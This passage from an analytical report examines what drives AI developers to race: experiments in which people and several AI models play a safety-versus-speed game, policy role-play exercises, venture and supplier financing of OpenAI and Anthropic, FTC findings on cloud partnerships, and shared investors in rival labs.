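People in the 10% group chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others. But the researchers added this group after the others had played, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

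They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In a regression that allows for such differences between pairs, the effect is less than half as large and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, people often copy a rival's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes the finding more plausible.

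The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Trailing players may also choose Unsafe for a reason other than fear of falling behind. Under the game's rules, a player who expects to lose faces no setback and earns an extra 1.4 by choosing Unsafe in every remaining round.

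Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry contributed to Unsafe choices. Measuring that would require a comparison group in which each participant develops the same technology alone.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Most were small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time.

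An average can hide very different ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous choice, the best predictor of what people chose. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by how they unfolded and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

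Fernández Domingos and Han's game-theoretic model predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. In the model, strategies that earn more spread through a population. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model came close to people's choices only when earnings had almost no effect on which strategies spread.

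The AI models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The larger models may do much better, but the study did not test their comprehension.

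A single line in the prompt could also make a simulated race safe or reckless. When that line described the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very averse to it, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to their choices.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. The rates of Unsafe choices were:

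| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Adding companies had no consistent effect, and each combination of model, risk level and number of companies was tested in only ten races. The payments also change with the number of companies. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 0.33 a round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four and loses 0.2 in a race of five. Safety is therefore less rewarding in larger races by design, and the results can't separate this from the effect of having more rivals.

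With no description of the executive in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when its company was last and 20% when its company was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when its company was leading or tied than when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because companies that had often chosen Unsafe were more likely to be in front.

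Unlike these races, the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes investors. Language models can play six AI developers, a regulator and four types of funder, including venture capital firms. Every simulated month, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and products. The funders then decide whom to support, using information such as test scores, market shares and reported accidents.

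Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study how the design of published tests affects the market, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Someone could also use it to compare markets with and without venture capital. But the simulation already assumes that money flows towards companies with high test scores, so the results would partly reflect its designers' view of how investors behave.

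### Role-play exercises

Unlike the race game, role-play exercises let participants bargain. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version of the game now called Intelligence Rising. Its designers worked with AI strategy researchers and wanted to reach people and organisations involved in AI policy, or hoping to be. They meant the game to teach, to explore plausible futures and to reveal gaps in research. Participants represent the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The people who run the games report that teams repeatedly reach agreements and have trouble making them last.

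In other exercises, nobody plays a company. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario by the research organisation RAND. Participants acted as senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This tests how a government might handle a disaster, but the scenario fixes the choices that companies made beforehand.

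These games are weak evidence of how likely any outcome is in reality. The organisers write the scenario and usually judge what follows from each move, so their beliefs about AI affect the result. People who sign up are likely to know more and worry more about AI than the average executive or investor. One player can also change the outcome. After one exercise about AI futures, a participant thought the team playing China could have been bolder, and wanted to try again with an earlier push for a deal.

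The number of runs is also small. An outcome with a 50% chance of happening has a 1-in-16 chance of occurring in four runs out of four. Role-play is more useful for finding moves that a mathematical model leaves out, because players can try things that nobody wrote into the rules.

### From the game to real companies

We can infer little about OpenAI or Anthropic from the 56% rate, because it depends on the payoffs the researchers chose. The prize was also only £2, and choosing Unsafe earned less than three pence extra in a round. Larger stakes could make people more careful, because they have more to lose, or more eager to win. Company leaders also differ from people who take online studies, and have months to think instead of two minutes.

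People's habit of copying a rival is more likely to carry over to companies, but a company can copy only what it knows about. The players saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and risk after every round, whereas Altman has said that he doesn't know how safely Anthropic works. A product launch is much easier to see than a cancelled training run or an extra month of testing. AI companies could therefore copy each other's haste more easily than their caution, unless they publish their safety decisions or let outside evaluators report them.

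Another difference is that the participants could not propose that both choose Safe, although at a maximum risk of 60% or 90% they would have earned far more that way than if both always chose Unsafe. The leaders of AI companies can make such a proposal in public, as Amodei has done.

In the game, the danger falls only on the player who created it, while in most of the mathematical models a catastrophe is shared. The results therefore don't test what those models predict about shared catastrophe. The experiment also can't show whether people would be more careful if strangers could be harmed too, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

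Finally, each player decided alone. In a company, staff, directors and investors can all intervene in a decision, and they may disagree. A new version of the experiment could test investors' influence by adding a third person who pays for a player's development, shares in the prize and can withdraw the money if the player falls behind. If players with such a backer chose Unsafe more often than players with the same money and no backer, that would be evidence that investors' demands add to the pressure from rivals.

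## What funding records show about venture capital's influence

The race game had no investors, so evidence of their influence has to come from real deals. Funding records show who paid an AI company, how much and sometimes on what terms, but not how fast the company would have gone with less money. Investors may also have backed a company because it was already moving fast, rather than caused its progress.

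### Who supplies the money

AI companies worldwide received $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture capital, up from 30% in 2022. Much of the rise in their share comes from a fall in investment in other industries, from more than $540 billion in 2021 to about $168 billion in 2025. AI companies raised almost as much in 2021, before ChatGPT, as they did in 2025.

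The share is higher in the United States. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, put it at 65% for 2025 in *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). In the first half of 2026, AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in US start-ups, or 86%, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026).

A few companies received most of this. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, investors put $122 billion into OpenAI, $30 billion into Anthropic, $20 billion into xAI and $16 billion into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Without the five largest deals, the quarter's total would have been 73% smaller, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, which also relies on PitchBook,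 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for over 60% of the money committed to US start-ups in the first half of the year. Their first-quarter rounds make up only 37% of the half-year total, so the rest of their share must come from second-quarter deals or a wider definition of "committed".

Earlier technology companies needed far less before they listed on the stock market. These are the totals in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, which appeared before Anthropic's listing:

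| Company | Raised from private investors |
|---|---|
| Facebook, before its 2012 listing | $2.4 billion |
| Uber, before its 2019 listing | About $20 billion |
| Anthropic | More than $130 billion |
| OpenAI | More than $180 billion |

PitchBook calls all of this venture capital, but much of it did not come from venture capital firms. Other kinds of investor supplied very large sums:

- Technology companies invest from their own profits. Amazon promised $50 billion of OpenAI's 2026 round, and Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Together these sums equal 35% of the $181.9 billion that PitchBook (2026) lists as OpenAI's total at the end of June.
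- State investment funds from the Middle East and Singapore have bought shares in Anthropic.
- Lenders also pay for computing. Meta borrows some of what it spends, and the chip company Broadcom offers Anthropic financing to help it pay the rent on equipment that Broadcom supplies.
- Stock market investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November. With a private sale and some extra shares, the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, as Zinner reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). It raised nearly as much in a week as it had in the previous five years.

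Venture firms have also lost the position they used to hold in the companies they back. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when the company went public, Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and each firm had a partner on the company's board. After Anthropic went public, its largest outside shareholders included Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%.

Venture firms didn't start the race at Anthropic either. More than 20 of them turned the company down in its early days, according to one of its investors, and many dismissed it as a science project. The first money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The venture firm Spark Capital led a funding round only in 2023. Anthropic might have stayed small if venture firms had kept refusing, but they evidently invested after others had taken the first risk.

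### How a supplier's investment returns as sales

The agreement between Anthropic and the chip company AMD shows how supplier financing works. Zinner describes it from the prospectus that Anthropic published for its listing:

1. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, in instalments that depended on the delivery and use of AMD's chips.
2. As the chips go into data centres that serve Anthropic, AMD earns revenue from them, and each milestone releases more of its investment.
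3. Anthropic can spend that cash on computing, including more of AMD's chips.
4. AMD gains again if Anthropic's shares rise in value.

When Anthropic listed, AMD paid early the first $2.5 billion that it had promised to release as milestones were met. Google similarly paid about $10 billion for shares, and the further financing it had promised on certain conditions fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion sooner and with fewer conditions, but this money was part of what its suppliers had already promised.

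A supplier can afford to pay more for an AI developer's shares than a venture firm can. Suppose a chip company invests $100 million in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip company $50 million to make. The chip company has paid a net $50 million for shares that would have cost a venture firm $100 million. Even if the shares turn out to be worth only $60 million, it gains $10 million. The advantage disappears if another customer would have paid full price for the same chips, because the supplier then gives up a $100 million sale. Supplier financing should therefore speed up a race most when suppliers have spare capacity.

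The supplier risks losing its investment and its customer at the same time. Sales it has partly funded also make demand look stronger than it is, which may encourage others to invest.

### The rights that came with the cloud companies' money

In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its staff set out the publicly reported sums as follows:

| Partnership | Investment | Promised spending on the investor's cloud services |
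|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google's reported investment in Anthropic was smaller than the purchases Anthropic promised to make from Google. The $4 billion figure for Amazon doesn't account for anything Anthropic promised in return for the second half of the investment. FTC staff called such purchases from an investor "circular spending" and saw them as a way to limit the investor's possible loss. One cloud company wrote that it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Another investor had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

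The deals also gave the cloud companies rights that varied by partnership. The cloud companies received a share of their partners' revenue as well as equity. At least one was entitled to advance notice of its partner's important decisions. At least one AI developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Some cloud companies could see their partner's revenue and customer numbers, place engineers in its teams, and use its technology. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

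An investor with advance notice and regular access to revenue figures has many chances to press an AI company to go faster, but none of these rights obliges the company to do so. The FTC found that the companies had used some of the rights more than others. Its report is heavily redacted, covers documents only up to September 2024 and makes no legal or economic judgement.

Sharing technology may have affected the race more than any pressure from investors did. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. Such an investor funds an AI company while learning how to compete with it. The documents also show why AI companies accepted such terms. At least one respondent believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnering with a cloud company was an important way to get the computing power they needed.

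### Research on whether money changes what start-ups do

Good opportunities attract money, so funding and invention can rise together without one causing the other. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found a way to separate the effect of funding from the effect of good opportunities. They followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010.

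Start-ups that got their first money in a hot market, when investors were funding many others, were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading. They also held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. This pattern suggests that investors had backed riskier and more original ideas rather than simply become careless, which should have made the survivors weaker too.

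To test whether the money itself caused this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the fundraising of buyout funds, which buy established, profitable companies. Pension funds and other limited partners often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, without separating buyout funds from venture capital. Venture firms therefore tend to have more money when buyout funds raise a lot, for reasons unrelated to new inventions. The two economists used buyout fundraising from five to eight quarters earlier to predict venture investment, and found that the predicted part still went to riskier and more original start-ups. Even the most experienced investors changed what they backed when money was plentiful.

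Rhodes-Kropf says in Smith School of Business' *Startup Investment* that "money can change innovation and innovation outcomes". He told MIT Sloan that in hot times, investors fund more radical projects in addition to everything they would have funded anyway. The method assumes that buyout fundraising has no other connection with how original start-ups are two years later. A long economic boom might break that assumption, for example by making both founders and pension funds bolder.

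This is good evidence that a surge of investment can create AI competitors that would not otherwise exist. In most of the patent-race models, an extra competitor shortens the wait for the invention. But the study measured which start-ups got started, so it provides little evidence about how fast or how carefully a large company works after many funding rounds. Its method would be hard to repeat with frontier developers because there are so few of them and because Amazon and Google don't get their money from pension funds' venture budgets.

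In *Venture Predation* (2023), Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture money also changes how companies set prices. In their account, investors give a start-up enough cash to sell below cost, and the low prices drive out rivals. The investors and founders then sell their shares to people who expect the company to raise its prices once it dominates the market.

Chicago School economists long thought this strategy made no sense, because a large company that sells below cost loses more than its smaller rivals, and the rivals can come back when it raises prices. Wansley and Weinstein answer that early investors don't need the company to earn back its losses. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for a stake in a start-up, which then loses $500 million of later investors' money selling below cost. If the investors who buy shares when the company goes public expect a monopoly and value the fund's stake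 at $600 million, the fund makes 30 times its money. Those buyers bear the loss if the monopoly never comes.

Wansley and Weinstein's main example is Uber, which by their count raised around $24 billion from private investors. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public. In New York, the apps' share of taxi and app rides rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber first made a profit in 2023, four years after its early investors could sell their shares. Wansley and Weinstein argue that the convenience of ordering a car by phone can't explain Uber's lead, because Lyft and even taxi companies soon had similar apps.

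Fortune (2023) reported their view that this harms invention because it draws money towards companies whose main advantage is the subsidy. The three companies they study in detail are Uber, the office company WeWork and the scooter company Bird, so applying the argument to AI requires separate evidence. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026). The loss is consistent with below-cost pricing, but also with a company that charges enough to cover the cost of each answer and spends heavily on research. Only figures for what an answer costs OpenAI could show which explanation is right.

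Below-cost pricing would also speed up AI development by forcing rivals to raise more money and grow faster to match the low prices. But if some rivals gave up, the race would have fewer competitors and would probably slow down.

### Cheaper speed, high valuations and large early rounds

Funding lets a company develop models faster than it could otherwise afford to. In April 2024, Dario Amodei said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At $10 billion, all the money Facebook raised before going public would have paid for a quarter of one model. A developer without Google's or Meta's profits would have needed investors to keep up.

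The order of events gives some support to the rival explanation, that investors follow progress. Venture funding for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what the technology could do, even though venture funding for AI as a whole fell between 2021 and 2023. However, Microsoft had helped pay for that breakthrough by putting its first $1 billion into OpenAI three years before ChatGPT. Hundreds of other investors arrived afterward, and their money bought the computing for the next models, so even investors who only follow progress can speed up further progress.

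A high valuation can put pressure on a company because investors who pay it are counting on future success. In late 2026, OpenAI was trying to sell shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose a buyer at that price wants to triple its money, and that investors will eventually pay 25 times yearly profit for the company. OpenAI would then need to be worth $3.75 trillion and earn $150 billion a year, and more if it sells new shares in the meantime. A company in second or third place would find that difficult. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* columnist who suspected the last thing OpenAI wanted was to become "the Lyft to an Uber".

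That is a columnist's guess about OpenAI's motives. Investors' own remarks show more clearly that they care about rank. One investor with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. But Anthropic had won many business customers with its coding tools before investors valued it above OpenAI, so here too investment followed commercial results. Anthropic also delayed a training run in the month it listed, despite its high valuation, though investors may forgive a short delay more easily when the company is in front.

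Venture firms eager to own part of a famous company are in a weak position to make demands of it. Axios reported that they have been promising their limited partners "access" to the leading AI developers, when they would once have promised skill in choosing companies. A firm that has to ask for the chance to invest can hardly tell the founders how fast to work, although the founders know what kind of growth attracted the firm.

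Some investors may fund a very large early round to frighten off competitors, whose backers might conclude that they can't match the money and give up. Elon Musk's advice that OpenAI should announce $1 billion instead of $100 million shows that founders think about how a sum looks to others. The funding data are weak evidence of motives, though. The OECD found that only 14% of AI deals worth over $100 million in 2025 went to early-stage companies. The average early-stage deal was $11.8 million, compared with $131 million for later ones. Large early rounds are therefore unusual, and a company may raise one simply because training a model is expensive from the start.

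If large funding rounds were meant to deter rivals, they have not worked very well at the frontier. xAI entered after Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Anthropic kept growing. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, argue that giant rounds don't take money from young companies, because the $112 billion invested in everyone else in the first quarter was close to recent highs. Both work for a venture firm that wants founders to keep coming to it. Also, a start-up with $12 million is no threat to a developer with $100 billion. If large rounds did keep new frontier developers out, they would probably slow the race.

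### Pooled funds and spending commitments

By 2024, the leading AI companies needed larger investments than most venture funds could make. Menlo Ventures raised $750 million for Anthropic through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that pools many investors' money to buy shares in one company. Thrive Capital created a similar vehicle for OpenAI.

Investors in a special purpose vehicle depend on a single company, unlike those in an ordinary fund, so they may worry more about losing everything and less about being first. They also have little contact with the company, since the firm that runs the vehicle deals with it for them. It isn't clear that they would push for more speed than other shareholders do.

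Venture capital's effect also appears modest in dollar terms. Menlo's $750 million was less than a tenth of the $8 billion Amazon had promised Anthropic by the end of 2024, and less than 1% of everything Anthropic raised before its listing. Investors joined these vehicles because Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing well, and Amazon or Google might have supplied the same money if Menlo had not. The vehicles may matter more as a sign of how venture firms are changing. According to PitchBook's note on 2025, funds of at least $500 million hold 58.7% of US venture firms' uninvested money, up from 39.9% a decade earlier.

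Spending commitments probably create the strongest pressure. Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. At that rate, the $117 billion from its listing would cover the payments for about 20 months if it were spent on nothing else. After that, the money would have to come from customers or new investors. A company in this position can delay one model by six weeks, but it would still owe the money if its revenue stopped growing for a year or two.

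Most of these commitments are to suppliers, so the pressure does not come from venture firms. The commitments may instead be a result of fast growth. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, and it may have signed the contracts because customers were already asking for more than it could provide. Whatever the reason, the commitments could make it hard for the company to slow down later.

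Owing money for computing also doesn't force a company to train more capable models. It could use the capacity to serve more customers with its existing models, do safety research, or rent to others. That would pay the bills as long as customers didn't leave for a rival with a better model, so the commitments put the most pressure on a company whose competitors keep improving their models. Suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent, but Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

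### Tighter money in late 2026

If investors' money speeds up the race, a shortage of it should slow the race. The autumn of 2026 offered a first, imperfect test. Shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already fallen to 49% below their peak and 15% below their June listing price. AI shares then fell generally. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026).

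In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments, as Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to decide, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). A financial adviser said that not one wealthy client was interested. All these accounts rely on the *Financial Times*, which spoke to six people familiar with the round.

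OpenAI caused some of its own difficulties. Investors complained that its accounts were hard to understand and that it was spending too fast. In September it told them that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the same falling market, although at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. OpenAI's reduced valuation was still 47% above its spring valuation of $852 billion.

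Landymore's account of the trouble mentions no cancelled training run, smaller chip order or postponed release. One reason may be that OpenAI still had money from its earlier round. Investors had committed $87 billion in the spring, not counting the $35 billion that Amazon had made conditional. At the latest rate, $87 billion would cover more than six quarters of operating losses, and the $10 billion cut in the target equals about ten weeks of losses. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI also pays for things that don't appear in its operating loss, and some of the money may arrive in stages.

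Venture funding had dropped even before the shares did. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that US start-ups had raised $515.8 billion by the end of September, and that AI companies took 82.7% of it. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves roughly $71 billion for AI in the third quarter, compared with an average of $178 billion in each of the first two. Yet Amodei thought AI was advancing much faster in the third quarter. The companies were presumably spending money they had raised earlier, so a shortage of new money may take a year or more to affect their work.

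Anthropic made the one known delay, for security and safety, when it had just raised more than any other company. A company with plenty of cash can wait, while one that is running short may feel it has to impress investors. OpenAI now hopes to list in the first half of 2027. The harder it becomes to raise money elsewhere, the more OpenAI gains from reaching the technological milestone that would release Amazon's $35 billion. Tighter funding could therefore make OpenAI hurry at first and slow it down only if the money runs out.

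If OpenAI does slow down in 2027, its motive will be hard to establish, because Altman was calling for caution during the same months in which investors hesitated. What OpenAI cuts would give some indication of its motive. A company short of money would probably cut spending on products, staff and data centres together, while one worried about safety would hold back its most capable models and keep selling the rest. Comparing OpenAI with Google would also help, since a shortage of venture capital should affect Google much less.

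Investors have been wrong about such turning points before. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025, an Axios writer suggested that it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue. In November 2026, at least four venture firms stood to make ten or more times their investment in Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Gains that large give limited partners a reason to keep funding venture firms, even after AI shares did badly in the autumn.

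## Investors who hold shares in several rivals

Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. Common ownership could slow the race, because an investor who owns part of two rivals gains nothing when one spends money to take customers from the other. It could also speed up the race by giving every competitor access to the same investors.

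### The norm against backing a competitor

A venture firm that backed a company in a new field used to avoid investing in that company's direct rivals. A partner at the firm often sat on the company's board and knew about its unreleased products, its prices and how long its money would last. A director owes loyalty to the company and can't easily be loyal to two companies that want the same customers. Founders also speak less freely to an adviser who would profit from a rival's success. Firms followed this norm mostly to protect their reputations, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024).

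The norm against backing rivals was weaker for investors who put large sums into older start-ups. SoftBank and Fidelity tend to invest in many companies, and by 2024 Fidelity had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Smaller venture firms were more careful. Around 2023 Sound Ventures, which already owned part of OpenAI, wanted to invest in Anthropic too. It first got permission from both Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, according to a person who spoke to the New York Times for the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compared the new practice of backing rivals to buying an index fund, which holds a little of every company in a market.

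### OpenAI's request to its investors

While OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to fund five companies that it considered close competitors, according to sources cited by Hu and colleagues. Three of them, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (co-founded by Ilya Sutskever), were developing AI models, and the other two, Perplexity and Glean, sold AI search tools. The request wasn't legally binding and didn't cover existing investments. Clark, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic*, thought it reasonable for a company to ask this of its backers, but noted that investors were increasingly funding rival AI companies to hedge against having picked the wrong one.

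Elon Musk and xAI asked a federal court to stop the practice, which they described as an order to "fund no competitors". Altman denied under oath that anyone had to give up rival investments to take part in the round. He said OpenAI told investors who were to receive confidential information regularly that it would end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. This condition is milder than the one in the press reports. Investors could back a rival but would lose access to the information, though the word "non-passive" seems to allow a small stake in a rival without any involvement in its business.

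In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to intervene. The judge gave little weight to the three news articles that xAI offered as evidence, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a statement from any investor. xAI's finance chief said that one OpenAI investor had refused to back xAI because of the request, but his statement came too late for the court to consider. The judge noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion, partly from OpenAI's own investors. So the request did not cut xAI off from money, though some firms may have stayed away because of it. The court decided only whether xAI needed emergency protection and did not rule on which account of the request was true.

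By early 2026 the norm against backing rivals had largely broken down among OpenAI's investors. Sequoia, which first invested in OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were expected to join Anthropic's next round, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Techzine noted that Sequoia's decision stood out because the firm had also backed Altman's first start-up.

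### How many investors OpenAI and Anthropic share

In June 2026, WIRED analysed PitchBook's data and found that roughly 90 venture firms and other money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, as NDTV reported. Of the 31 investors that Anthropic named in its latest funding announcement, at least 13 also owned part of OpenAI. Many of the shared investors had also backed xAI.

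In September the New York Times counted at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic. They made up 41% of OpenAI's investors and 32% of Anthropic's, almost the same percentages as in June. Both counts come from PitchBook, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The higher count in September may reflect better records as well as new deals.

Both counts may also be too low, because private companies don't have to publish their shareholders. The September list includes some investors who bought their shares from employees or earlier backers and may never have dealt with the company. Almost 30 of the 90 investors in WIRED's count were hedge funds, private equity firms or wealth managers, which often invest in several companies in the same industry. Most importantly, both counts treat a fund with $1 million in each company the same as one with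 $1 billion in each, so they don't show what fraction of either company the shared investors own.

As of June, some firms had backed only one of the rivals. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst in Anthropic. Thrive and Menlo had each created a special purpose vehicle for their chosen company, so they had more at stake than most.

Kyle Stanford of PitchBook told WIRED that the change came about because venture funds have grown and back more companies, and because start-ups stay private for longer and raise more money. Investors also back rivals for fear of missing the winner. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the New York Times that few large funds want to say "We missed both".

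Backing two rivals instead of one makes a fund more likely to own part of the winner, but it doesn't raise the average return. Suppose a fund has $20 million, each company has an even chance of winning, and the winner's shares return ten times the investment while the loser's become worthless. If the fund puts everything into one company, it gets either $200 million or nothing, an average of $100 million. If it splits the money evenly, it gets $100 million whoever wins.

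### How shared owners could slow a race

In the theory of common ownership, managers try to increase the value of their shareholders' whole portfolios, which may include shares in a rival. A manager then acts as if each dollar of the rival's profit were worth *w* dollars of the company's own. The manager ignores the rival's profit when *w* = 0, and the two companies behave as if they had a single owner when *w* = 1.

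The effect on speed can be illustrated with the earlier example of two companies in a patent race, where the prize V is 100, the discount rate r is 0.1 and the cost parameter c is 200. (The numbers are invented.) Company 1 now chooses its hazard to maximise U₁ + w·U₂, the value of the race to itself plus *w* times its value to the rival. A win ends the race for both companies, so at the best speed

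V − c·h₁ = U₁ + w·U₂

If both companies use the same *w*, they choose the same hazard h, and the condition becomes

((3 − w)/2)·c·h² − ((1 − w)·V − c·r)·h − r·V = 0

At *w* = 0.5 this is 250h² − 30h − 10 = 0, which gives h of about 0.27.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Hazard of each company | Expected wait | Value to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.9 years | 31 |
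| 1 | 0.18 | 2.8 years | 32 |

Shared ownership could therefore have some of the effect of a pacing agreement without the companies having to trust each other. But *w* depends on who owns the shares and how much influence each owner has. In a common version of the theory, each shareholder's influence is proportional to its stake.

Suppose the founders of companies A and B own half of their respective companies, and one fund owns the other half of both. An extra dollar of profit at A brings its founders 50 cents and the fund 50 cents. The founders and the fund have equal influence over A's manager, who therefore values that dollar at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An extra dollar at B brings A's founders nothing and the fund 50 cents, so A's manager values it at 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives *w* = 0.5.

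Now suppose that 50 separate funds own that half, and each fund holds 1% of each company. Each fund has 1% of the influence and receives one cent of each extra dollar, so together they add 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the manager's calculation. The founders still add 0.25. The weight on the rival's profit falls to 0.005/0.255, or about 0.02, and the companies' speed stays at about 0.36. Shared investors own as much as before, but they have almost no effect because the funds act separately while the founders act as a block.

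### Evidence from drug companies, start-ups and airlines

*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) studied venture firms that owned shares in competing drug developers. It followed individual drug projects and found that when one start-up had fallen behind, these firms held back its projects, withheld funding and steered its research elsewhere. This can save money when two companies are testing similar drugs, but it can also leave patients with one drug instead of two, and therefore a higher price.

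*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (2024), by Eldar and Grennan, gives a more favourable picture. US company law normally stops directors from taking a business opportunity that belongs to their company, which makes it risky for a venture capitalist to sit on the boards of two similar start-ups. Delaware let companies waive that protection in 2000, and several other states did so later. Eldar and Grennan compared start-ups before and after these changes and found that more venture capitalists became directors of several start-ups in the same industry, and that start-ups in those industries raised more money, failed less often and had more successful exits.

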